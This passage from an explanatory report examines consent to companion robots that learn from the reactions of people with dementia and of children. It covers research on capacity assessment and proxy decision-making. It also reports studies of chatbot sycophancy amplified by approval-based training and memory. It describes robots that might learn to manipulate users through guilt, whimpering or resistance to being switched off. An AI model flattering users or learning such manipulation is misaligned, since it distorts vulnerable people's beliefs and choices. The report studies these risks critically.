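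The thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may not have been the only cause. OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and it described its explanation as an early assessment.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from a much larger number of real users. The researchers analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, looking for exchanges that could distort people's beliefs or lead them to judge or act against their own values. Severe potential to distort beliefs, the most common of the severe problems, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. Among more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for harm received a higher share of thumbs up than average.

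Each rating covered a whole conversation, so it does not show which reply the user liked, but the result suggests that real users sometimes reward the behaviour that Williams and colleagues simulated. Some people in the main study later regretted sending messages that Claude had written for them, and one said "it wasn't me". A thumbs up given straight after the conversation would not have reflected that regret.

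People with unimpaired judgement are also susceptible to flattery. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that 11 AI models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. In one experiment, described in a 2025 preprint by Cheng and colleagues, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a more critical chatbot. Those who used the sycophantic one rated themselves 25% more in the right, were 10% less willing to repair the relationship, and rated the chatbot's answers 9% higher in quality. These effects held when the researchers controlled for personality, demographics and attitudes to AI, so a manufacturer could not solve the problem by screening out older customers.

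### How training and memory increase agreement

Approval does not always favour flattery, and the effect of training depends on whether it does. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse training on human preferences mathematically. In the simplest case, every reply that agrees with a user's false belief earns one reward and every reply that corrects it earns another. Their result then reduces to:

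new odds of agreeing = old odds × exp(k × gap)

The gap is the reward for agreeing minus the reward for correcting, and k measures how strongly the training favours high rewards. Suppose a woman tells her robot she has taken her evening tablets when she has not. At first the robot agrees 20% of the time (odds of 0.25) and otherwise suggests checking the box. If agreeing earns 0.2 more than correcting her and k is 5, the robot will agree about 40% of the time after training. If k is 10, it will agree about 65% of the time. If correcting her earns 0.2 more instead and k is 5, agreement will fall to about 8%.

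A small preference for agreement can have a large effect under strong training. In computational experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that such preferences were common and changed the models' behaviour in every configuration they considered. They propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to stop sycophancy from increasing. But to apply this penalty in the example of the tablets, the robot would need to know whether she had taken them.

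How strongly people prefer agreement depends on whom researchers ask and how. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three collections of human judgements about chatbot replies. People chose the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, but by only 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and the difference was often largest where agreement was appropriate. However, when users made mistaken moral claims, voters on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare replies to their own questions, favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while people in a collection that sampled five countries to capture diverse values favoured the less agreeable one by 2.3 points. The collections differ in other ways too, but a robot's user is more like the Chatbot Arena voters because she judges replies to what she herself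 has said.

Developers can use a language model as the judge instead, but this adds its own bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write grading criteria for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The criteria for social harmony rewarded avoiding contentious corrections even when the user was wrong. A small model trained on criteria that emphasised 20 such values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% when the criteria favoured the opposite values. The researchers had picked values likely to show this effect. When values were chosen at random, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it.

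A chatbot can also become more agreeable without further training, just from having information about the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a one-paragraph profile of an invented user just before the user's message. Inappropriate agreement rose by 7 percentage points on average, while a profile of somebody else made little difference. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) used two weeks of real conversations from 38 American students. Summaries of what a chatbot could remember about each student raised overly agreeable advice by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro and 33% in Claude Sonnet 4, but made no significant difference in GPT 5.1. A companion robot that stores a woman's life story might therefore correct her less often, even if it was never rewarded for pleasing her.

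### What carries over to robots

Whether a robot can learn to manipulate its user depends partly on what it is able to do. The school robot that learned French could only choose among three translations, so approval could not have taught it to flatter a child. In the formula above, a behaviour that starts with odds of zero stays at zero. A robot that talks through a language model can do far more, but even a simple robot could learn to manipulate its owner's feelings. If a robot seal treats stroking as approval, and its owner picks it up and strokes it when it whimpers, it may learn to whimper whenever she puts it down.

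Kubota and colleagues cite research showing that a physical body can make a robot more engaging and trustworthy in social interactions. Other studies they cite found that a trustworthy appearance affects whether people intend to buy a robot, and that people with dementia trust a robot more if it resembles someone familiar. Robots can also hold people's attention by adapting to them, for example by changing tone when a listener is distracted, which can help the listener remember the material. These findings suggest that a manipulative robot could be more persuasive than a chatbot, but the claim that training on approval would make a robot manipulative is only inferred from the chatbot experiments.

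Engagement is useful in therapy, but rewarding a companion robot for it is risky. If a robot is rewarded for how long a woman talks to it, it gets less reward when she spends the afternoon with her daughter. Kubota and colleagues worry that a robot that learns a person's likes and dislikes could become a "perfect companion" whose company that person prefers to other people's. They also warn that the person may be distressed when the robot is taken away.

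Kubota and colleagues are also concerned about dark patterns, which are designs that trick people into doing something they do not want to do, such as sharing personal information. They fear that robots in dementia care could use charm and personal knowledge to sell products, or make themselves hard to switch off. They were mainly thinking of deliberate design, but the experiment by Williams and colleagues suggests that a robot could learn similar tricks from feedback alone, and its manufacturer could then truthfully say that nobody had designed them.

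Williams and colleagues expect the problem to be worse when learning is local, with a separate model for each user. A gameable user may then provide all the feedback their model learns from. Shared learning mixes the feedback of a few gameable users with everyone else's, although the 2% result shows that this gives little protection.

Agreement can still be good care. Kubota and colleagues describe a professional carer who let a former accountant with dementia believe that she was keeping the care organisation's books. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026), a study of Reddit posts, found that isolated or traumatised people often sought affirmation from chatbots for emotional support, though some users described becoming dependent on it. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) raises the possibility that the warmth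 people want from AI is what makes it sycophantic. But the carer could stop playing along if the woman tried to pay a real bill, which a robot would not learn to do from her smiles alone.

### Permission for a robot that will change

OpenAI tested its update and still did not foresee how it would behave. If a family agrees in general terms that a robot may adapt to their mother, the agreement most plausibly covers changes she would recognise as for her benefit, such as slower speech or better music. It does not obviously cover the robot learning that guilt stops her from sending it away.

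Kubota and colleagues recommend "ongoing consent", in which the robot asks for agreement at several points and answers questions about what it does. This helps when a person forgets or her condition changes. However, a robot that has spent months learning how to win her approval is a poor choice to ask whether she still agrees. Her daughter may also see that she is content and assume all is well, even though the robot has learned to produce that contentment. It would be better for a person to ask while the robot is out of the room, and for her answer not to be used as feedback for the robot.

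Before delivery, the manufacturer should explain to the user what the robot treats as a reward. A robot that learns which subjects make the user smile may behave the same on the first day as one that learns how to keep the user talking, but the user could reasonably accept the first robot and refuse the second.

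## Whether the user can agree: capacity, understanding and assent

Explaining what a robot treats as a reward helps only if the user can follow the explanation and use it to decide. Clinicians and researchers judge this by whether the user can understand the relevant information, appreciate that it applies to her own situation, reason with it and express a choice.

Someone can have one of these abilities without the others. For example, a woman might correctly explain that companion robots learn from how their owners react, but say that hers would never do that because it is her friend. She understands the information but does not appreciate that it applies to her own robot.

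### The MacArthur interview

Researchers often test the four abilities with the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Clinical Research (MacCAT-CR), an interview that Appelbaum and Grisso developed in 2001. *Assessing children's competence to consent in research by a standardized tool* cites a review of 23 instruments in which the MacCAT-CR and the MacCAT-T, its counterpart for medical treatment, had the most empirical support.

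The interviewer explains the study and then asks about it, so the questions differ from study to study. According to *Promoting successful participation of people living with Alzheimer's disease and related dementias*, the interview has 21 items and takes about 20 minutes. Each answer earns 0, 1 or 2 points. *Decision-making capacity for research participation among addicted people* describes a Spanish version about an imaginary drug trial, in which 13 of the questions tested understanding.

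Reasoning is harder to score. In the treatment version, according to *Anxiety Impacts Consent Capacity to Treatment in Alzheimer's Disease*, people earn points for naming consequences, comparing alternatives, anticipating effects on their daily lives and making a choice that follows from their own explanation. The interviewer does not have to agree with the choice. This is a useful safeguard because doctors and researchers tend to judge a child competent when the child decides as they would, according to a study cited in *Informed consent instead of assent is appropriate in children* (Hein, De Vries and colleagues, 2015).

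The interview has no pass mark. The interviewer has to judge whether the person's abilities are good enough for the decision at hand.

### Why a diagnosis does not settle the matter

Vossberg, Rolfes and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Decision‐Making Capacity in Early‐Stage Alzheimer Patients*, gave the treatment version to 30 people with early-stage Alzheimer's disease and 30 people without dementia. The patients scored significantly lower only on understanding, averaging 5.08 out of 6 compared with 5.50 for the people without dementia.

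Even there, the groups' scores overlapped a good deal, with standard deviations of 0.64 and 0.54. If the scores were normally distributed, a randomly chosen patient would outscore a randomly chosen healthy person about 31% of the time. A clinician who went by diagnosis alone would therefore often misjudge which of two people had understood better.

Patients who could name more animals in a minute understood more. Those who remembered more of a word list after a delay also understood more, but the link was weaker. Vossberg and colleagues suggest that people at this stage have trouble taking in new information but can mostly still reflect on it. If so, a woman with early Alzheimer's disease may need to be told about the robot's learning again before each decision, but may still be able to weigh it sensibly each time.

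The study probably understates slightly how difficult consent is for early-stage patients. Its patients came from a private practice, and more than half had degrees. The patients scored 3.97 out of 4 for appreciation, so the questions may have been too simple to reveal a difference. Vossberg and colleagues cite earlier research that used another instrument and found impaired appreciation and reasoning in mild Alzheimer's disease. Their own study excluded people with moderate or severe disease.

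### "May this robot learn from how you react to it?"

A researcher could adapt the interview to a companion robot that learns from a woman's reactions at home. An honest explanation might be: "This is a machine. It keeps track of when you smile, how long you talk and when you send it away. It will do more of whatever makes you smile and keeps you talking. In a few weeks it will behave differently, and we can't tell you exactly how. The company will use what the robot learns from you to change other people's robots. You can have the robot with the learning turned off." The last two sentences would be true only of some products.

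No study seems to have used the MacCAT-CR for this decision, so the following table is an extrapolation. People at the same stage of dementia also differ widely.

| Ability | A question to test it | How someone with mild dementia might fail | How someone with advanced dementia might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | What does the robot do when you smile? | She follows the explanation but soon loses part of it, such as the part about other people's robots | She cannot connect her smile today with what the robot does next week |
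| Appreciation | Will it learn from you? | She agrees that robots learn but thinks that hers simply likes her | She takes the robot for a living animal |
| Reasoning | How would your days differ with and without the learning? | She remembers the benefits but forgets the drawbacks | She cannot keep both possibilities in mind |
| Expressing a choice | Do you want it to learn? | She changes her answer several times in one conversation | She says yes to everything, or does not speak |

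An interviewer can detect automatic agreement by reversing the question. If a user says yes to both "Do you want the robot to learn?" and "Would you rather it stayed as it is?", neither answer is strong evidence of what the user wants.

Appreciation is probably the hardest of the four abilities here. The near-perfect scores in the Alzheimer's study, which involved a pill, may not carry over to a robot that behaves as if it were fond of the patient.

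Tamir (2025), in *Ethical governance of AI-based humanoid carebots*, considers a sliding scale on which riskier decisions require more capacity. Agreeing to a robot's company would require fairly little. But Tamir adds that a robot designed to seem human might require more, because the user has to recognise that it only seems human, and that this could be self-defeating if the robot's benefits depend on her trust. The scale seems more useful when applied to each thing the robot learns. A user needs little capacity to agree to the robot learning how loudly to speak, but much more to agree to it learning what stops her from sending it away.

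Someone who lacks all four abilities can still show whether he wants a robot near him. *Ethical considerations in the use of social robots for supporting mental health* (Hung, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes Mr Lee, a care home resident in Canada with advanced dementia who could not sign a consent form. A care worker noticed that he smiled and leaned forward when others played with Lovot, a wheeled robot that responds to hugs and stroking. During his own sessions, staff and researchers watched for signs of discomfort, such as turning away.

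Mr Lee's leaning forward is good evidence that he wanted to touch the robot, but not that he would let a robot learn from him. His assent could cover the visit, but someone else would have to give permission for any learning.

### What children understand about machines that remember and learn

Many children aged seven to nine already know that a machine may remember what they tell it, and they test whether it does. *If My Toy Could Talk* (Xiao, Rajapaksha and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop at five American primary schools in which 76 children of this age designed talking AI versions of their own toys. Of the 68 children whose messages the researchers analysed, 36 tested the toy's memory. One child typed "my name is Isabella your name is Mia" and the next day asked the toy its name.

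It is harder for users to notice that a robot has learned from their reactions than that it has learned a name. A child can check whether the robot knows a name by asking it one question, but to discover that it tells more jokes because she laughed last week, she would have to compare its behaviour over time. When a toy in the workshop did something unexpected, children usually corrected it or tried again, and few went back to change its settings. A setting that turns off learning might therefore be of little use to them unless an adult pointed it out.

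Children are less sure whether the device they are talking to can think or feel. Andries and Robertson (2023), in *Alexa doesn't have that many feelings*, surveyed 166 Scottish children aged 8 to 11 about smart speakers and interviewed 28 aged 6 to 12. In the survey, 29% believed that a smart speaker could think for itself and 39% were unsure, while 28% believed that it had feelings and 37% were unsure. Among the eight-year-olds, 49% trusted their speaker as much as a friend and 13% trusted it more.

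Their explanations of how it worked varied just as much. One child thought people sat at computers typing the answers, while an older boy described microphones and a large collection of recorded voices. A girl of about ten wondered how Alexa could know so much if it was only six years old. She seemed to assume that machines learn by growing up, as children do. If so, she would have little reason to think her own reactions were teaching one.

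Children are least familiar with where their information goes. In the survey, 71% said they would be upset if strangers could hear what they told their speaker, yet none of the children interviewed seemed to know that other companies might already have some of their data. In *Toys that Listen*, McReynolds, Hubbard and colleagues (2017) studied nine pairs of parents and children with internet-connected toys and found that the children often did not realise that others might hear what they said. When one parent explained how widely a conversation could spread, the child answered, "That's pretty scary" (University of Washington, *Kids, parents alike worried about privacy with internet-connected toys*, 2017).

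Children can understand more than this suggests if the explanation is concrete. A boy of about ten told Andries and Robertson that secrets might travel from one Alexa to others, and that somebody else's speaker would then repeat them. Whether or not smart speakers work this way, his description is a fair first account of shared learning, and an adult could build on it.

Practice may also help. In *Exploring Machine Teaching with Children*, Dwivedi, Gandhi and colleagues (2021) had 14 children aged 7 to 13 train image-recognition programs and test one another's. They recommend letting children exchange their models and inspect the data. Before asking for assent, a researcher could similarly let a child teach the robot a wrong word and watch it repeat the word to a classmate.

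### When assent becomes meaningful

The best evidence on age comes from Dutch hospitals. In *Key factors in children's competence to consent to clinical research*, Hein and colleagues describe MacCAT-CR interviews with 161 patients aged 6 to 18 who were eligible for real studies, mostly randomised trials. They report that children aged 11.2 or over were generally competent to consent, that those aged 9.6 or under were not, and that those in between were in transition. Age explained most of the difference in competence between children, followed by intelligence.

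Parents judged their children competent more readily than the experts did. A parent's assurance that a child understands the robot is therefore useful, but it does not replace asking the child to explain it.

These ages may be too low for a decision about a robot. Critics cited by Hein and colleagues object that the interview measures rational argument and neglects emotions and values, and a child's values may still change. Hein and colleagues also distinguish calm decisions from those made in a state of excitement, when people rely more on intuition. People deciding whether to join a study usually have time to reflect, but a child who has just met a robot and wants to keep it may not be calm.

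The British pupils who taught a robot French were eight or nine, so probably few of them would have been competent to consent to a clinical study. They could still assent, because assent only has to fit a child's abilities. No study has established the age at which assent becomes meaningful, and it probably depends on what the child is agreeing to. A six-year-old can say whether she wants to play with a robot, and her "no" should count. By the age of seven to nine, many children can agree to let a robot remember what they say and, after some practice, to let their taps change its answers. Agreeing to let a company use what the robot learned seems to require an understanding that many children still lack at ten or eleven. Legal age limits are separate and vary between countries.

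The machine also has to recognise a child's choice. In *Toys that listen, talk, and play* (Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026), a study of eight children aged 6 to 11, a boy made his choice clear by telling an AI toy "Go to bed", but the toy kept talking because the command was "go to sleep".

### Whether information is enough

The four abilities concern what a person does with information. Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025) argue in *Knowledge Isn't Power* that, with social robots, even a well-informed person may be unable to make a meaningful decision.

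Social robots work by getting people to respond to them as if they were alive. Faces, gaze and lifelike movement trigger these responses from infancy, and the responses persist even when people know the robot is a machine. This can undermine informed consent, which requires people to take in information and make their own decision. Someone who keeps reacting to the robot as a friend has not fully taken in what they were told, and their decision is not really their own if the robot's behaviour steers it.

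Berzuk and colleagues support this with experiments. In one, people doing a dull task knew they could stop at any time, but whenever they tried to, a robot urged them to continue. Nearly half obeyed, although many thought the robot was broken or mistaken. In another, people helped a robot for nearly 30% longer when it adapted its script to their cultural background.

This is good evidence that robots can put pressure on people who know what they are dealing with, but not that nobody can consent. More than half of the people in the first experiment did not give in, even though the robot was in front of them the whole time. Someone deciding at home whether to have a robot at all is under less pressure. Berzuk and colleagues compare attachment to robots with attachment to film characters, which people feel while knowing that the characters do not exist. Involuntary affection does not rule out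 consent, since people who feel it can still validly decide to buy a film ticket or get a dog.

Berzuk and colleagues stress that robots lack mutual vulnerability with their users and can sense far more than their appearance suggests. They could point out that a dog, by contrast, is affected by its owner and has no hidden cameras. These differences are serious, but a manufacturer can disclose a camera or leave it out.

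Learning strengthens their argument in one respect. A woman may be unable to help smiling at a robot seal, and if the robot learns from smiles, she trains it whether she wants to or not, even if she has been told. She can still agree beforehand that her smiles will count, just as a patient who cannot control her heartbeat can agree to let a doctor measure it. But unlike a heart monitor, the robot may learn how to cause the response it measures, so her agreement would have to cover that too. A designer could also offer her a version that learns only from a button or from spoken instructions.

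Berzuk and colleagues also call for better design. They acknowledge that social robots may seem incompatible with informed consent, but propose making the deception as transparent as possible and limiting it to matters with little bearing on the user's decision. Above all, they say, designers should avoid influencing whether people choose to interact with the robot. They are more pessimistic about a humanoid robot for autistic children, where they suggest that informed consent may be "a convenient legal fiction". A good explanation may help the parents, but the child may not be able to follow it.

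The argument does not rule out consent by adults who can remember the explanation and decide away from the robot. It applies much more strongly to someone who has forgotten the explanation by the afternoon, because they then have only the robot's friendly manner to go by.

### Whether better explanations help

Some people who don't understand a first explanation will understand a better one, but the evidence on what makes an explanation better is mixed. Vossberg and colleagues showed 14 of their 30 patients a brain scan, a diagram of a drug's effect and the drug in its box. These patients averaged 4.85 out of 6 for understanding, compared with 5.27 for the patients who saw none of these materials. The difference was not significant, and the groups were too small to rule out a benefit. All the patients who tried the materials beforehand had called them helpful.

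Other trials that Vossberg and colleagues review suggest that conversation helps more reliably than pictures or presentations. Multimedia tools made no significant difference for people with mild or moderate Alzheimer's disease. In another study, people understood the information equally well from a slideshow or an improved consent form, but explaining it again aloud was associated with higher scores. A systematic review favoured longer discussions and improved forms, and a randomised trial found that a memory and organisational aid improved capacity to consent. Results for illustrations conflict, and in one study the illustrations confused older people.

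This fits the finding that early Alzheimer's disease mainly affects how people take in new information. To explain a learning robot, a researcher might make one point at a time in short sentences, leave a card with the main points on the table, ask the woman to put each point in her own words, then correct any mistakes and ask again. This takes time. *Because I am something special* reports that researchers who adapted the MacCAT-CR for children, with simpler terms and repeated questions, needed 35 to 60 minutes.

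The robot could give some of the explanation itself. The study of connected toys suggested that a talking doll should say "I'll remember everything you say to me", because a child might not understand a red recording light. A learning robot could similarly say, "You laughed, so I'll tell more jokes." Such statements are clear and timely, but they also make the robot seem more like a person, which worries Berzuk and colleagues.

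Demonstrations avoid some of this difficulty. In *Demonstration Based Explainable AI for Learning from Demonstration Methods* (2024), people who saw what a robot had learned from them predicted its behaviour more accurately but did not rate their own understanding any higher. This result and the patients who praised aids that brought no measurable gain suggest that asking "Do you understand?" is a poor way to test understanding.

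Asking for a prediction would be better. A researcher could play two songs, let the woman smile at one and show her that the robot then plays it again. The researcher could then play a third song and ask what the robot will do if she smiles at it. No one seems to have tested this with people who have dementia. It might suit them because they could point to the answer instead of finding the words. However, a correct prediction would not show that they knew the company was learning too.

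## Who may agree for someone else: parents, guardians and other proxies

If a person cannot weigh the decision even after a careful explanation, someone else has to agree or refuse for them. In *Ethical Robot Design Considerations for Individuals Suffering from a Neurodegenerative Disease*, Sylvester, Temesgen and colleagues call proxy consent or an advance directive crucial when developers train assistive technology on the data of people who cannot consent. They do not discuss how a proxy should decide, and researchers often leave proxies to work this out alone. *Research involving adults lacking capacity to consent* examined 42 study documents from England and Wales. All of them explained why the researchers were contacting the proxy, but only 13 gave any advice on how to decide.

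### Three ways to decide

Law and medical ethics offer proxies three standards, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* gives their usual order of priority. If the person left an advance directive, meaning instructions she wrote while she still had capacity, the proxy follows it. Without one, the proxy uses substituted judgement, which means working out from her past decisions and values what she would have chosen. If there is too little evidence for that, or if she never had capacity, the proxy uses the best interests standard and does what is best for her.

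Suppose a retired librarian wrote in a directive eight years ago, after reading about smart speakers, that no device in her home may record her or learn from her. Two years later she joined a long-term study of ageing and gave the researchers her medical records, because she wanted to help people who would get dementia in the future. She now has dementia, and a university has offered her a companion robot. The robot learns how fast to speak and which music to play, and it passes on what it learns to a model used by other people's robots. Her daughter has to decide whether to accept the robot on her behalf.

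If the daughter follows the directive, she can accept the robot only with its learning switched off. If she asks what her mother would have chosen, she may well allow everything, since her mother gave away her records for much the same purpose. If she asks what is best for her mother, she will probably allow the local learning, which could make the afternoons more pleasant, and refuse the shared learning, which carries some risk for her mother and no benefit.

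Under the usual order, the directive takes priority. But on this view a directive is itself an aid to substituted judgement, so the daughter could interpret it in light of her mother's later behaviour and conclude that it was aimed at companies selling speakers. She could also be persuading herself of this because she wants her mother to have the robot.

### Earlier values or present wishes

The order of priority works well for someone in a coma, who has no new wishes. A person with dementia may have new wishes that conflict with her earlier ones. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin and the law professor Rebecca Dresser disagree about which should prevail.

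In *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, Dworkin (1986) argues that we should respect even unwise choices because autonomy lets people shape a whole life according to their own values. He prefers this reason to the view that people usually know their own interests best, which alone would give little weight to a choice made years ago about an unfamiliar illness. People with serious dementia have lost the general ability to shape their lives this way, though they may still manage particular decisions. Dworkin therefore gives authority to the decisions they made before they lost it, which he calls precedent autonomy.

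Dworkin tests this on a Jehovah's Witness who has signed a document refusing blood transfusions. If the man pleads for a transfusion while he is competent, he has changed his mind and doctors should give it. But if the accident that led to his needing blood has also deranged him, and he would be appalled after recovering to learn he had been given it, Dworkin thinks the transfusion would violate his autonomy. The same reasoning applies to someone with dementia who begs for treatment that she once refused in writing. Dworkin admits that this view is austere and that there may be good reasons to treat her anyway, but he does not think respect for her autonomy is one of them.

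In *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives*, Dresser (2018) doubts that people writing advance directives can make good decisions about their future care. They tend to overestimate how much illness or injury will reduce their well-being, and many adapt to a life they would once have dreaded. They may also later forget the values behind the directive. She wants families and professionals to consider how each option would affect the patient now, and to reject those that would cause pain or distress. Her earlier reply to Dworkin, *Dworkin on Dementia* (Dresser, 1995), argued that directives to hasten death should sometimes be set aside when patients can still enjoy and take part in their lives.

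Dworkin and Dresser disagree about whether something can still be in a person's interest once she has stopped caring about it. In later work, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dworkin separated experiential interests, such as enjoying an afternoon, from critical interests, which are interests in having what one values come true. A sailor who loved his wooden boat has a critical interest in its preservation, and it makes sense to look after the boat for his sake even when he is dead. Dresser replies that a proxy can affect only the present and the future, so serving past interests is no use.

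Agnieszka Jaworska takes a middle position, holding that a person's present interests keep their authority as long as the person can still value things, even if too confused to act on those values without help. Seana Shiffrin sets a lower threshold and would protect a person's choices as long as the person can exercise their will at all.

A robot that learns from smiles and long answers collects evidence almost only about experiential interests. It therefore favours Dresser's side of the dispute by default, though crudely, because she asks for a careful evaluation and the robot only counts reactions. Suppose a woman never spoke about her first marriage. Her robot finds that questions about it produce her longest answers, and asks more of them. On Dworkin's later view, she may still have a critical interest in keeping the subject private, but the robot cannot learn this if nothing she now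 does expresses it. Jaworska would look for signs that she still values her privacy, such as going quiet when her son comes in. A robot that measured only the length of her answers would record a short answer and miss the reason for it.

A relative can solve this problem by telling the robot to avoid the subject, but Dworkin's argument gives that instruction only limited support. Precedent autonomy requires a past decision that anticipated the present circumstances, and the woman's forty years of silence were a habit rather than a decision. Dworkin says that precedent autonomy plays no part for the great majority of people with dementia, who have made no such decision. Very few people can have left instructions about a learning robot, so even a follower of Dworkin would usually have to decide by the person's best interests. Here, the woman's old habits would be evidence of what is good for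 her.

Dresser defends present wishes partly because people adapt to their illness, but some of those wishes may instead result from what the robot has learned to do. If a woman was indifferent to the robot in January and asks for it all day in June, her proxy cannot easily tell whether she has adapted to her illness or the robot has shaped her wishes. Wishes that she also expresses after the robot has been away for a while seem the safer guide.

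For music and conversation, where little is at stake and mistakes are easy to correct, the woman's present wishes should probably prevail. Her earlier values matter more for private subjects and shared learning, because her reactions don't show what she thinks of either.

### How often proxies guess right

Substituted judgement depends on how well the proxy can predict what the person would choose. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, summarise their 2006 review of 16 studies. Researchers asked patients which treatments they would want in imagined situations and separately asked their proxies to guess the answers. Across 151 scenarios and 19,526 pairs of answers, the proxies were right about 68% of the time. Proxies whom the patients had chosen did no better than next of kin, and discussing the patient's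 wishes beforehand did not help.

Clayton, Supiano and colleagues (2024), in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, reviewed studies whose scenarios involved dementia or other cognitive impairment. The median accuracy of proxies' predictions was 71%, with a range of 33% to 100%. The evidence conflicts on whether discussion improves these predictions. Some of the reviewed studies found that it did, but *I Wish I Knew*, a study of older couples, cites research in which discussion only made proxies less likely to answer that they did not know.

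In a study covered by Clayton and colleagues' review, Whitlatch and colleagues asked 267 pairs, each made up of a person and their proxy, about 24 values. Proxies generally knew which values mattered to the person, but significantly underestimated how much 16 of the 24 mattered. For example, a daughter may know that her mother values privacy but underestimate how much. This result may be more relevant to daily life with a robot than the treatment scenarios are.

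Raw accuracy can also flatter proxies. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* compared 200 patients with their proxies in imagined stroke scenarios, two of them about joining a trial. The researchers calculated kappa, which corrects for lucky agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the easiest scenario, a choice between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, 96% of patient-proxy pairs agreed. But 97.5% of patients and 97.5% of proxies chose the drug, so patients and proxies matched at random would have agreed about 95% of the time. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was therefore only 0.18. For an ordinary randomised trial, 43 patients would have wanted to take part, and the proxies identified nine of them. For an adaptive trial, which changes as results come in, kappa was −0.02, so the proxies did no better than chance. Of the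 scenarios in these studies, the adaptive trial is the most similar to a learning robot, though the resemblance is loose.

A person's wishes about research seem harder for a proxy to predict than their wishes about treatment, because people have said less about research. *Proxy consent to clinical research participation* (2026) notes that patients may have talked to their proxies about an illness and its care, but that proxies are likely to have less information when the decision concerns research. Hardly anyone will have told a relative what they think about other people's robots learning from their conversations.

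Many people, however, do not insist that a proxy decide as they would. *How Important Is 'Accuracy' of Surrogate Decision-Making for Research Participation?* surveyed 503 people aged 50 or over about future dementia research. Depending on the study described, 57% to 71% would let a proxy go against their stated wishes. A large minority would not, so a proxy needs to know whether the person would allow it.

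None of these studies covered decisions about robots, so the 68% figure does not estimate how well a daughter would predict her mother's choices about one. More than 90% of the scenarios that Shalowitz and colleagues reviewed involved saving or prolonging life, and a daughter may know her mother's taste in music far better than her views on ventilators. Unlike the proxies in those studies, a proxy who agrees to a robot can also watch what happens and change the decision. Still, the figures are a good reason not to treat a proxy's agreement as the user's own.

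The choice of proxy also matters. Robertson, Cooper and colleagues (2019), in *Comparing proxy rated quality of life of people living with dementia*, collected 1,056 pairs of ratings by staff and relatives in 86 English care homes. The two sets of ratings correlated only weakly (0.35), and relatives were more likely to rate a resident's quality of life as poor. A care home that asked only its staff whether a robot was helping residents might get a more favourable answer than relatives would give.

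### What people with dementia and carers accept

Green, Dao and colleagues (2026) report a 2023 online survey about robots in *Social robot design preferences as reported by stakeholders*. They received complete answers from 11 people with dementia, 90 relatives or friends who were carers, 11 professional carers and four healthcare providers. All groups found it acceptable for a robot to keep data to personalise what it does. Relatives and people with dementia often put safety ahead of privacy, and one participant with dementia wanted recordings that could reveal elder abuse. Professional carers and providers put more emphasis on privacy and consent.

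Carers judged animal-like robots the most acceptable to people with dementia, but the people with dementia preferred telepresence robots, which let them see and talk to someone elsewhere. Two people with dementia found Paro, the robot seal, too childish, while a carer called it "cute, cuddly, and non-threatening". This evidence is weak because one group had only 11 people, but it fits the studies in which proxies guessed wrong.

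These answers support letting a robot remember what a user likes, but they don't show that people accept shared learning or a robot that learns from their expressions. Green and colleagues call the word "personalization" ambiguous, and a respondent may have pictured a machine that stores a list of favourite songs. The participants with dementia lived in the community and could complete an online survey, so their views may differ from those of people who need a proxy.

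Almost all the professional carers and providers wanted each resident to have their own robot, partly because staff would not have to keep reprogramming it. Having separate robots would also make a proxy's task simpler, since each robot would not have habits learned from another resident.

### The carer who also teaches the robot

When Kubota and colleagues discussed the woman who wanted more than ten popsicles a day, carers suggested that a robot could "be the bad guy" and refuse her so that the carer did not have to. The researchers also consider having the robot leave the choice to her, which would be worse for her health, explain the refusal, or distract her. They expect a personalised robot to be good at distraction because it would know what else she likes, but they acknowledge that distraction also restricts her autonomy.

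Suppose her husband looks after her and, as her proxy, agrees that the robot may learn. He then teaches it by pressing a button whenever it talks her out of a popsicle, and he benefits because he no longer has that argument ten times a day. There is nothing shameful in an exhausted carer needing relief, and Kubota and colleagues accept that providing it may be a good thing. But the robot receives the same signal whether he approves because her blood sugar is high or because he is tired of being asked, so it might also learn to talk her out of other things, such as phoning her sister.

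The robot also has to combine his feedback with hers. If each successful distraction earns +1 from him and −1 from her, and the robot weights them equally, the average is 0. If the designer counts his feedback twice because his judgement is sound, the average becomes (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33, and the robot keeps distracting her. An engineer who chooses that weight decides whose wishes prevail, probably without thinking of it as a proxy decision. Kubota and colleagues give a similar example, in which a woman enjoys baking, her carer wants her kept away from the oven and a clinician advises against desserts. They point out that when the people teaching a robot disagree, it is harder to say who is responsible if the robot does harm.

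The three standards help a little with the popsicles. A directive is unlikely to mention them. Under substituted judgement, a proxy would consider how strictly she used to manage her diabetes. Under best interests, the proxy would weigh her stomach and blood sugar against one of the few things she wanted while she was ill with cancer. A limit that makes sense for someone expecting decades of life may make less sense for her. A doctor could suggest a daily limit, and the robot could apply it as a fixed rule that covers only popsicles. Someone other than her husband should approve any further refusals he wants to teach the robot.

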